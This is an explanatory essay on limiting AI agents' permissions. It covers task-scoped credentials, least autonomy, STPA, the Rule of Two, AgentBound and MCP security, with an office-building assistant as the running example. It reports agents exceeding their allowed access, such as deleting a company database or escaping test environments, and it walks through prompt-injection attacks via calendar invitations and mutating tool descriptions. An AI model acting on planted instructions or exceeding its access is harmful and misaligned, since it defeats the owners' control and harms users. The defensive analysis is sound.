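A fixed set of permissions makes this worse, because it has to cover everything the assistant might do in a year. Companies usually set permissions by role, since nobody could change an employee's access for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, so software can work out the permissions when somebody assigns the work. The paper's tests suggest this is feasible. A request to book a room for Thursday would then give the assistant access to free times and bookings, but not to the heating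 or the door logs.

Some tasks turn out to need more access than expected. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, note that narrow permissions lead to more requests for approval. They propose that an agent start with very little access and acquire more within limits set by its owner. The agent would see a penalty attached to each permission, so it could choose a plan that needs less access and give up permissions it no longer needs. A badly behaved agent might ignore the penalties, but the owner's limits would still apply.

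Restrictions can also waste an agent's time if nobody explains them to it. In a small experiment in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent had to send something only to eligible recipients. In some runs, it had no stated purpose and no limits on its searches, and the only control was a check at the moment of sending. The agent tried to reach ineligible recipients two to twelve times in each of these runs, and the check blocked every attempt. These runs took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 under the full set of controls, and in two of them the agent reached no recipients at all. The building assistant should therefore be told that it can't heat a room above 23 degrees, in addition to being prevented from doing so.

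The other weakness is that an AI may persuade people to give it more access. The checklist includes whether the model is capable of this. Since AI has already out-argued elite debaters in text conversations, a deployer should probably assume that it is. Stix and colleagues consider the risk low if the assistant can't prompt the user for permissions, but an assistant that can write free-form email can ask the administrator for them, even if its designers left out a request button. Limiting the assistant to the fixed message about moved meetings prevents this too.

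If the assistant needs a way to request more access, the request should go to someone other than the person waiting for the result. A receptionist with six annoyed guests in front of her is likely to grant full calendar access if the assistant says this will find them a room, and much less likely to remember to withdraw it the next morning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises deployers to require explicit reauthorisation for anything outside an agent's scope. An expiry time on each grant would end the access even if she forgot to withdraw it.

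Somebody also needs the authority to reduce access that was part of the original plan. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found that the governance frameworks it examined specify the authority to expand an AI's deployment but not to contract it. An office can have the same problem. The manager who bought the assistant can let it read the door logs, but a security guard who notices it doing so at midnight may not know whether he is allowed to revoke that access.

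### Checking the list against actual access

All of this assumes that the deployer knows what the agent can reach. Kumari reports in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* that OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in July 2026 that AI models had reached real organisations from test environments meant to be closed. A list of permissions may therefore be wrong, and someone has to test it against what the agent can actually reach.

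If the agent has access that isn't on the list, nobody has reviewed that access. The opposite error is listed access that the agent should have but lacks. Users will complain about missing access but probably not about excess access.

The office building's door system might offer outside software only one role, which can both view the logs and unlock doors. The calendar service might let any account that can book a room also edit every meeting in it. Or the assistant's account might belong to a group that gets access to the finance folder six months later, when somebody grants it for the group's human members.

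The settings page may not show what the assistant can do, so the tester should use the assistant's own account on the machine where it runs. The tester can try each forbidden action on something harmless, such as unlocking an empty cupboard, cancelling a dummy booking or writing to a test address that is not on the approved list. If the action succeeds, the checklist is wrong, but a refusal shows only that the system blocks that particular route.

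Other routes may exist, such as the stored token that the PocketOS agent found. As *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* claims, nobody can misuse a credential that the system never issued, but an older one with the same powers may still be in a file. The tester therefore also has to search the assistant's environment for stored secrets and check which network addresses it can reach.

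Stix and colleagues want deployers to repeat the checklist at regular intervals and whenever the risk changes, for example when a more capable model replaces the old one or people start using the inbox for more confidential information. The test of actual access needs repeating more often, because an update to the door system can change what the assistant can do without anyone at the company deciding to change it.

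## Finding harm that no single permission reveals

A company can test every permission on an agent's list, find each one accurate and narrow, and still have an agent that does harm by combining them. An agent with 20 tools has

20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of tools, and

20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples.

A reviewer who spent five minutes on each check would need under two hours for the single tools, about 16 hours for the pairs and 95 hours for the triples. One more tool would add 20 pairs and 190 triples, which would take another 17.5 hours to check. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, so the reviewer needs a way to find the few that could cause harm.

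### What a check on each action misses

Software that checks an agent's actions one at a time has the same problem. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that had permission for each action but could exceed its user's consent by combining them. It did so in 22 of 60 runs, with no attacker involved. A guard that checked only whether the actions fitted the user's request made no measurable difference, but one that checked their combined effect prevented every violation. The rate probably depends heavily on the model, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of failure they tried on it.

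Some leaks don't show even in a complete record of one run. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that is allowed to tell people when its user is free but not why she is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday at ten when her other appointment is an ordinary meeting, but leaves that time out when the appointment is a confidential interview. Each reply looks harmless by itself, and only someone who compares them can see that the offer depends on the reason she is busy.

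Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any leak of this kind, however good its underlying model is. Each run is compliant by itself, so flagging one would be a false alarm. None of the six guard systems they surveyed compares runs. But if the assistant can see only whether its user is free or busy, it never learns why the user is busy and cannot leak the reason. That is a good argument for examining access before the agent starts work.

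The name of a setting can also mislead a reviewer. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's work folder, and determined which ones three coding agents could bring about. One agent, OpenCode, has a planning mode that restricts file editing, but in that mode it could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in its ordinary mode, because it could reach them by other routes. Another agent, Gemini CLI, has a planning mode that also closed most of the other routes, which reduced the outcomes it could bring about from 552 to 76.

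### Least autonomy and reach through other agents

An agent can also cause harm through other agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, by Christophe Parisel, proposes limiting both what an agent can access itself and what it could bring about through the agents it can influence. For example, an agent that approves requests for payroll data may have no permission to open the data but still control who does.

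The theory arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and individual resources. It measures how far apart two actions are by the "blast radius" between the resources they use:

d = F × 2^−(2k + 1)

Here k is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources. It is 0 if that unit is the whole company and 1 if that unit is a division. F runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Two actions on the same resource have a blast radius of zero.

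Two agents "meet" if one can read something the other can write, or if they can message each other. Messages count in both directions, since a reply can carry a planted instruction as easily as a request. If agents meet through a shared resource, the influence of one on the other is the largest blast radius between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. If they exchange messages, the calculation includes all their actions. In the theory, an arrow runs from one agent to another when the first agent's influence on the second reaches a threshold, θ, that the company chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it can do itself, plus everything that can be done by the agents it reaches by following arrows.

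A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. No agent's effective autonomy may include two actions further apart than a budget, τ. The company must have authorised every arrow. And no two agents may "collude", which they can do in any of these ways:

- an agent that controls another's access can also influence that agent
- an agent can influence whoever controls its own access
- one agent can influence another, and between them they can reach two areas that the company wants to keep separate.

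Despite the name, the agents don't have to intend anything. The definition covers only what their permissions make possible.

### One indirect path to the side door

Suppose the office building's assistant works alongside two other agents. A visitor agent keeps the guest list, and a door agent unlocks the side door for people on that list. The assistant messages the visitor agent when a meeting has outside guests.

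```
Building assistant  <-- messages -->  Visitor agent

|

guest list

|

v
                                      Door agent  -->  side door
```

The assistant's calendars, bookings and temperatures belong to one division. The guest list and the doors belong to different departments of another division, and the company has already withdrawn the assistant's access to the door logs. F is 1.75 throughout, with θ = 0.21875 and τ = 0.5, as in Parisel's example. Each agent works within a single division, so its actions are at most 1.75 × 1/8 ≈ 0.22 apart, well within the budget.

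The assistant can influence the visitor agent by message, and the visitor agent can influence the door agent through the guest list. (The door agent also reads the lock sensors, which are far enough from the guest list to reach the threshold.) The assistant's effective autonomy therefore includes unlocking the side door. Its calendars and that door have only the company as a whole in common, so they are 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875 apart, which exceeds the budget. An outsider who hijacked the assistant with a calendar invitation, as in the attack on the apartment windows, could have it tell the visitor agent to expect a contractor at nine o'clock, and the door agent would let him in.

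Measuring the agents separately would not reveal this. The message link, which can connect agents that share no resource, is essential here because agents that meet only through shared resources cannot exceed the budget together unless one of them already exceeds it alone. This follows from a property of the blast radius that Parisel proves: the distance between two points is never greater than the longest step on any route between them.

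The theory also classes the visitor agent and the door agent as colluding, because the visitor agent controls who gets in and can influence the door agent, even though the company designed them to work that way. Authorising the arrow does not clear the finding, because the theory prohibits collusion on every arrow. Parisel treats such findings as reasons for a review rather than as evidence of an attack, and a company with many approval steps would have many to review.

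A more worrying weakness is that the measure of influence through a shared resource includes only what the second agent reads, not what it does. Suppose the visitor agent writes only the guest list, and the company narrows the door agent's access so that it reads only that list. The blast radius between the guest list and itself is zero, so the arrow disappears, along with the finding that the assistant can open the door, even though the door still opens for anyone on the list.

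The theory's labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not physical safety or availability, and the theory does not account for the order of actions. It can show that the assistant can reach a heating control, but not that heat could hurt someone.

### STPA and the overheated room

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers use in aviation and for autonomous vehicles, an analyst starts from the harm by naming an unacceptable loss, and draws a control structure that shows who commands what and what information comes back. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes the chain from losses to hazards, then to unsafe control actions, and finally to the constraints that would prevent them.

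In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to language models that use tools. They identify what each person affected by an agent values and treat the opposite as a loss. In their example, a calendar agent can list events, change them and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and accidentally tells colleagues about the appointment.

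The user values privacy and the colleagues value prompt notice, so the analysis produces two rules. An email must not include other people's private information, and every change to an event must directly trigger one email to each attendee. Without the second rule, a developer could protect the user's privacy by having the agent send nothing, and the colleagues would turn up at the wrong time.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies STPA to a company's coding agent, with an oversight team and a software engineer above the agent in the control structure. One unsafe action the paper highlights involves the oversight team's command to shut an agent down, so the analysis also covers mistakes by the people in charge.

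Suppose one meeting room in the office building opens onto a secure corridor. Its door needs a badge to open from either side, and both the badges and the cooling work only while the room is booked.

| Step | Result for the meeting room |
|---|---|
| Loss | Someone dies or falls seriously ill from heat |
| Hazard | People cannot leave a room that is becoming dangerously hot |
| Control structure | The assistant changes bookings; the door and the cooling follow them; nothing tells the assistant whether the room is occupied |
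| Unsafe control action | The assistant cancels a booking while people are in the room |
| Possible causes | It picks the wrong booking, or an outsider has planted an instruction |
| Constraints | The door always opens from inside without a badge; the cooling runs whenever the room is occupied |

The earlier limits on the assistant do not prevent this. It never sets a temperature outside 19 to 23 degrees, and it cancels only bookings it made itself. The door and the cooling also work as their designers intended. The danger comes from connecting both to the bookings, and the best remedy is to change the door, which the assistant has no permission to control.

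In STPA, analysts check whether each command could be unsafe to give, to withhold, to give at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop too soon or continue too long. If a meeting overruns and the assistant fails to extend the booking, the people inside face the same hazard. A review of permissions would miss this case because the assistant causes the harm by doing nothing.

Going from 20 commands to 40 raises the number of such questions from 80 to 160, while the number of pairs rises from 190 to 780. The questions are harder, though, and need people who know how the doors and the cooling work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* calls such methods labour-intensive and describes a tool that uses a language model to help. When its developers applied STPA to the tool, the hazards they found included a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report that goes out with errors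 unresolved. The company would therefore still need someone who could spot the tool's mistakes about the building.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simple rules take much less work. In a June 2025 post, Simon Willison warned against combining three particular capabilities, and Meta proposed a broader version of this rule that October.

| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
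| Input | "Exposure to untrusted content" | The agent "can process untrustworthy inputs" |
| Access | "Access to your private data" | The agent "can have access to sensitive systems or private data" |
| Effect | "The ability to externally communicate" in a way that could be used to steal the data | The agent "can change state or communicate externally" |
| Rule | Avoid combining all three | No more than two within a session, unless a person approves the agent's actions or another reliable check validates them |

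In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) tells people who connect tools from different sources that the only way to stay safe is to avoid the combination entirely. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It also allows an agent to switch between pairs during a session. For example, an agent could search the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate before opening internal files.

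With its original permissions, the office assistant breaks both rules because outsiders can get text to it by sending invitations, it reads everybody's calendar, and it can email anyone. If it sees only free and busy times, it no longer reads the text of invitations, and it satisfies both rules as long as it reads no other outside material.

The rules can differ for an assistant that reads invitations and controls the heating but has no private data or email. The trifecta does not apply because there is nothing to steal, but a stranger could still turn off the heating. Under Meta's rule, the assistant has all three properties and needs supervision if the company counts the heating as a sensitive system.

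Meta at first labelled every pair of properties "safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule for covering more than data theft, but objected that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent without the access property should be unable to access any system that matters to its user's security. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply resolves the objection only if deployers recognise which systems matter, and they may not count a meeting room's booking system among them.

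Both rules miss harm that needs no outsider's text. Suppose the assistant can again read full calendar entries, but only ones employees wrote, and it has to move Anna's meeting. It emails Bob that Anna will be at the hospital. No untrusted content was involved, so the assistant satisfies both rules, as would the calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues describe. The room could also overheat without an outsider's involvement.

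Meta acknowledges that its rule does not sufficiently protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and also recommends least privilege. One of its examples is a coding agent that can change parts of a company's live systems but reads only filtered, trustworthy material. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had the same kind of access, and nobody had hijacked it.

A deployer who applies the Rule of Two can also miss a combination spread across several agents or sessions. If one agent reads strangers' email and writes bookings, and another reads those bookings along with private calendars and sends email, each may appear to have only two of the properties. But the second agent has all three, because a stranger's words can reach it through a booking. The deployer therefore has to trace text back to its original author, and an influence graph can help.

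Software can enforce such a rule. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a filter that prevents any agent at a fictional company from both reading the database and sending external email or web requests. If a task seems to need both, the filter removes the agent's permission to communicate externally. It does this even if the agent has read nothing from an outsider, so an agent could not look up a customer's order and email her the delivery date.

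### Choosing between the methods

| | Least autonomy | STPA | Trifecta and Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | High at first, then mostly automatic | High, with a new analysis for each loss | Low |
| Information needed | Every agent's permissions, a map of resources, who approves what | Commands, feedback and how the physical equipment behaves | Whose text the agent reads, what it can access and what it can send or change |
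| False alarms | Likely for ordinary approval steps | Scenarios that are possible but very unlikely | Many useful assistants, since they read, know and send things |
| Main blind spots | Physical harm, sequences, narrow agents that share one resource | Losses that nobody listed, connections that nobody drew | Mistakes, the agent's own choices, malicious users |

Least autonomy takes a lot of work to set up because somebody has to label the company's resources, record which approvals control which access, and choose θ and τ. The calculation itself is easy. With 50 agents and 20 actions each, a computer has to compare at most 50 × 49 × 20² = 980,000 pairs of actions. Lowering θ can only add arrows and collusion findings, so a low setting won't hide a problem, but it will give the company more findings to read.

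Nobody has shown that any of these methods reduces accidents in a working office. Parisel illustrates least autonomy with ten invented agents. Doshi and colleagues checked their calendar rules in Alloy, a program that searches a logical model for counterexamples. It quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them, and normal rescheduling remained possible. But Alloy searched only sequences up to a fixed length, in a model where every piece of data already carried a correct privacy label. Doshi and colleagues have not yet tested the rules with real tools.

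The trifecta has the most practical evidence. Willison lists attacks of this kind that researchers demonstrated against products including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Slack. These attacks show that the combination is dangerous, but not that an agent without it is safe. Meta's rule is based on the same attacks and on hypothetical examples. Its premise that filters are not yet reliable has stronger support. According to Willison, 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

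Trials are scarce in this field. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering. Of these, 11 were about attacks, 12 about defences and only two about agents in operation.

An office with one assistant can apply the trifecta and the Rule of Two in an afternoon, since they need little more than the list of permissions. It should then use STPA for the few losses it could not reverse, even if the assistant passed both rules, because a person can be trapped in a hot room without any prompt injection. Once the office adds a second agent, someone should draw the influence graph by hand, including every shared list used to open a door or release a payment, however small its blast radius.

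## Enforcing narrow permissions on an agent's tools

After a deployer decides what an agent may do, software has to enforce that decision for every tool the agent can use, and the number of tools is growing quickly. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found 177,436 public tools in February 2026, about 36 times as many as in January 2025.

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of tool servers, for software that uses MCP. Of 73,338 candidates, 19,388 were genuine servers with clearly described tools. These servers offer about nine tools each on average, so a deployer who connects five gives an agent about 46.

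A language model sorted the tools by what they do. About half only read data, 13% analyse it, and 36% act on the world, for example by editing files, sending email or steering drones. People who checked samples agreed with these labels 81% of the time. Tools that act on the world rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein could match download figures to only 3,854 servers, and a download doesn't show that an agent ever used the tools. The calculation also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so someone who installs an email server only to search old messages adds to the total for sending. This is still a reasonable way to measure access, because the agent can now send email.

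General-purpose tools, which control a web browser or run any program, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. They are the hardest to restrict. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has one obvious risk, but a browser can download either a file the task needs or malware. Stein expects that checking each use will become arduous for users.

### AgentBound's permission lists

Many tool servers run on the user's computer with all of the user's privileges, so a server that reports the weather may also be able to read private documents. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) addresses this form of ambient authority with an idea from Android, where an app has to declare that it needs the camera or the internet.

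In AgentBound, each server comes with a list of permissions, drawn from a set of 18, and can use only those. The set includes reading, writing and deleting files, running commands, connecting to the network, using the camera, and reading environment variables (settings where programs often keep passwords and tokens).

The user then makes each permission specific. For an agent that has to document a program, the user might let the file server read the code folder and write to one file, and let the web server contact one documentation site. If the agent requests a kind of access that isn't on a server's list, AgentBound stops the run.

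Enforcement takes place outside the model. AgentBound runs each server in a container, a closed-off environment on the same computer with access only to the folders and environment variables the user has allowed. A firewall blocks connections to any address the user has not allowed. A planted instruction may lead the model to request a private file, but the server cannot open a file outside its container.

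The container can't restrict a server that runs on somebody else's computer, and the researchers have not built fine-grained controls for the camera, microphone, location or clipboard. The container also downloads and installs a server's software before the firewall starts, so any code that runs during installation has unrestricted network access.

### Drafting the lists automatically

Each server needs a list of permissions, and most developers have never written one. Bühler and colleagues therefore had an AI model draft five lists from each server's code and documentation, and had a stronger model merge them into one. They did this for 296 of the 300 most popular servers on PulseMCP, a directory of about 6,000. The work cost $99.25, including a second set of lists that used Android's permissions for comparison.

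The paper's headline figure is that 80.9% of the drafted lists are correct. This comes from asking the developers of 96 servers to check them. Of these, 71 did not reply, 17 accepted the list, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The headline figure is

17 / (17 + 4) ≈ 81%,

so it rests on 21 answers. If the four unresolved cases count as failures, it falls to 68%.

Two of the researchers also wrote permission lists by hand for 48 servers. The drafts matched these lists on 787 of 816 decisions (96%) about whether a server needs a given permission. That figure makes the drafts look better than they are, because hardly any server needs Bluetooth or a microphone, and leaving them out counts as a match each time. The whole list matched for 28 of the 48 servers (58%). A person therefore still has to check each draft, though correcting one takes less work than writing a list from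 scratch.

Of the 29 mismatches, 23 were permissions the draft left out and six were permissions it added. Omissions are the safer mistake, because people notice missing access sooner than excess access. One developer did spot an extra permission, pointing out that his server never read local files.

### Attacks that the container stopped and missed

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on their own malicious server and on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The table gives five examples.

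| Attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A server reads a private login key and sends it to an outsider | Stopped | The container does not hold the key |
| A map server secretly contacts an attacker's address | Stopped | The firewall allows only the real map service |
| A weather tool changes its description after several uses and tells the agent to collect secrets from a system file | Stopped | The container does not hold the file |
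| A clock tool's description tells the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments | Missed | The payment server contacts its usual address |
| An outsider slips commands into a server's database queries | Missed | The server needs the database to work |

According to the paper's description of each case, AgentBound stopped the attacks on eight of the 14 servers, partly stopped the attack on one and failed to stop those on the other five. The researchers wrote the lists for ten of these servers themselves during the test, so the result shows what a good list can do rather than what an unchecked draft would do.

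Enforcing the permissions adds little delay. In the tests, servers took roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer to start. Each operation then took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.3 milliseconds longer on a Linux machine, which is negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to reply.

### Why a necessary permission can still be too broad

The firewall missed the payment attack because a firewall checks where a message goes but not what it contains. The attack needed no extra access, since the payment server already had to contact the payment service. The server did so, but gave the wrong recipient.

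Of the 296 servers, 83% need to make outgoing connections, according to their drafted lists. A map server needs to reach only one service, so the server's owner can name that address. A server that fetches web pages for research may need to reach any site, and requesting a web address that contains stolen text sends that text to the site's owner. An email server needs to contact only the company's mail system, but that system will deliver a message to anyone.

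The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes the same problem with GitHub. Users who connected an agent through GitHub's tool server gave it access to all their repositories, so an attacker could make the agent copy private material into a public repository. A firewall would have allowed every request, because they all went to GitHub. Only GitHub could have refused the copy, because it records which repositories are private. For services like this, the deployer needs to give the agent a narrower credential, as was also true of the token used to delete PocketOS's database.

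### What MCP leaves to the deployer

MCP provides little of this protection by itself. The NSA says that authorisation is optional in MCP and that many servers don't check who is calling them. When a server does issue tokens, the standard doesn't require them to expire. The NSA also quotes an acknowledgement in MCP's own documentation that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles".

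A server can also change after a user has approved it, often without the user having to approve it again. In one demonstration, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool had a harmless description when the user installed it. After the tool's second use, the server replaced that description with one that made the agent expose the user's WhatsApp messages. Running the malicious server in a container might not have prevented this, because the trusted server had permission to read the messages.

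The NSA recommends running each tool in a sandbox, such as a container, and sending outgoing connections through a filter that allows only named addresses and methods. It also recommends that software check the arguments of every call (the values that the agent fills in) against an expected range and the purpose of the call. Organisations should keep an inventory of their tool servers and scan their networks for unapproved ones. Otherwise, an office that restricts its official agent can miss a server that an employee set up on a laptop.

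### A separate identity and a credential for each task

A container puts the same limits on a server regardless of who is using the agent or what they asked for, but companies usually want access to depend on both. In July 2026, Microsoft advised companies to give each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose, instead of letting it use an employee's account or share a password with other agents. A company can then shut off one misbehaving agent without stopping the others.

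The agent keeps this identity, but its privileges should change with the task. Microsoft suggests small roles built around tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, with separate roles for reading and writing. If a task needs an extra privilege, the agent gets it for that task only and loses it automatically afterwards. Microsoft warns about the usual alternative, in which a team gives an agent permission to read, later wants it to fix what it finds, and grants broader access than the team intended.

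OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes how to tie an agent's access to its task. When an employee makes a request, the system creates a task token that records who made it, which agent is handling it and what it is for. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular resource and action. The resource then checks the credential, so the limits don't depend on the agent staying within its task.

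OpenAI illustrates the benefit with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier is on the approved list and the price is within the limit, so a check on the payment alone would allow the renewal. But renewing a contract creates a new legal commitment that nobody asked the agent to make. A credential issued for approved invoices would not cover the renewal.

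The approach depends on someone describing the task correctly. If the company defines the task as "keep our suppliers paid", the renewal arguably falls within it. Expiry also has limits. OpenAI notes that stopping a task may leave its credentials valid and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way, so a company has to be able to stop the task and revoke its credentials.

Microsoft sells identity management and OpenAI sells agents, and neither company's document reports a test of its advice. Goel's experiment, which removed stray secrets from an agent's environment, supports part of the advice, but he works for Microsoft. University researchers evaluated AgentBound, but their evaluation covers containers, not task credentials. The advice follows from the principle of least privilege and is probably sound, but a buyer should ask for evidence that a particular product blocks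 what its vendor says it blocks.

Official standards are not ready either. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible project at NIST, the US standards institute, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and ask the public for advice. Their questions include how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need, and how to tie an approval to the person who gave it. The project would leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

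*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. In mid-November 2026, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, had a summary of the responses but no finished guide, and its status was still "Soliciting Comments".

NIST also asked more broadly how to secure agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the most common requests in the replies, including narrowly scoped credentials, least privilege, a way to undo an agent's actions, and human oversight that increases with the risk. Suppliers, researchers and government agencies therefore largely agree on what to build, but their agreement is not evidence of how well these measures work.

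### Which actions need a person's approval

Microsoft would require extra approval when an agent deletes data, exports it or changes privileges. OpenAI's list of actions that need approval includes sending money, changing records and contacting customers. Neither would require approval for routine work, because an agent that asks about everything saves no time and may train people to click "yes".

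The evidence for that last concern is weaker than its popularity suggests. Goel warned of this "approval fatigue" but did not measure it. In AgentBound's security tests, one tester gave all the consent, so the tests do not show how a busy employee would respond to the same dialogs. The operator of MJ Rathbun gave up on oversight, telling the agent to stop asking and respond by itself, but one case cannot show how common this is.

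Even without a measured rate, it is possible to work out where approval is worth its cost. Let p be the probability that a request is wrong, q the share of wrong requests that the reviewer catches, H the harm that remains after people have undone what they can, and c the cost of a review. Approval is worthwhile when

p × q × H > c.

Suppose that a review takes one minute of an employee's time and costs $0.50, and that an attentive reviewer catches 90% of wrong requests. These figures and those below are invented.

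| | Change a meeting room's temperature | Delete an archive that has no backup |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the request is wrong (p) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harm that remains (H) | $5 | $50,000 |
| Value of an attentive review (q = 0.9) | $0.045 | $45 |
| Value of a habitual "yes" (q = 0.1) | $0.005 | $5 |

Reviewing the temperature request costs about eleven times what it saves, even though that request is ten times as likely to be wrong as the archive request. The archive request is worth reviewing because nobody can restore the archive. But if the reviewer has stopped reading the requests, that review loses $40 of its $45 value. If frequent temperature requests wore the reviewer down, no longer sending them for review makes the archive safer and saves time.

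Reversibility is a good way to sort requests, with two qualifications. First, OpenAI notes that reading a confidential file changes nothing in the system, but nobody can undo a disclosure, so some reading also needs approval. Second, someone must notice a mistake in time to reverse it, which is unlikely if an agent switches off a server room's cooling on a Friday night.

The reviewer also needs enough detail to judge the request. A prompt like "Allow the assistant to use email?" is hard to refuse and doesn't identify the specific action. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination, as in "Send the payroll file to this outside address".

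### "Set the third floor to 19 degrees"

Suppose Maria, who manages the office building from the earlier examples, types this request to the building assistant. The third floor has six meeting rooms, an open-plan office and a server room. As before, the assistant may set temperatures only in meeting rooms, and only between 19 and 23 degrees.

| Stage | What the software checks or records | Result |
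|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent is asking, for whom and for what task | The assistant, for Maria, to change the third floor's temperature |
| Permission | Which rooms the task's credential covers | It accepts the six meeting rooms and refuses the other two |
| Range | Whether the value is between 19 and 23 degrees Celsius | 19 is just within the range |
| Approval | Whether the change is hard to undo | It is easy to undo, so nobody has to approve it |
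| Log | Maria, the assistant, the task, each room, the old and new settings, the time, and the refusals | Someone can restore the old settings |

The assistant's language model turns Maria's sentence into a separate command for each room, and the building system checks those commands instead of the sentence. If the model misreads "third" as "fourth", the system refuses the commands because the credential does not cover the fourth-floor rooms. The assistant should tell Maria that it has set only the meeting rooms and that she has to ask the building engineer about the rest, or she may assume the whole floor is done.

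The range check has to use the controller's own units. If an agent sends 19, meaning degrees Celsius, a controller that works in Fahrenheit would treat it as 19 degrees Fahrenheit, or about −7 degrees Celsius. A controller with a permitted range of 66 to 73 degrees Fahrenheit would reject the command. As with a home thermostat, the check should be in the controller, with an independent limit as a backup.

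The credential expires after ten minutes, so the assistant cannot use it to change the rooms again the next day. If the assistant had asked to switch off the heating on every floor for the weekend, the building system could have held the command until a person approved it, because the pipes could freeze while nobody was there to notice, and repairs would be expensive.

A stranger could also hide the same request in a calendar invitation. If Maria has only asked the assistant to read out her meetings, the credential for that task covers her calendar but not the heating, so the building system rejects it. A permanent role that covered both would have allowed the request.

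But suppose Maria has asked the assistant to prepare the rooms for today's meetings. The task now includes setting the temperature, so the stranger's command passes every check. The permitted temperature range limits the harm to a cold room. The log shows Maria's name beside a change she never asked for, and an investigator can connect the change to the invitation only if the system also recorded where the instruction came from. Booth and colleagues list such records among the things their project may explore.
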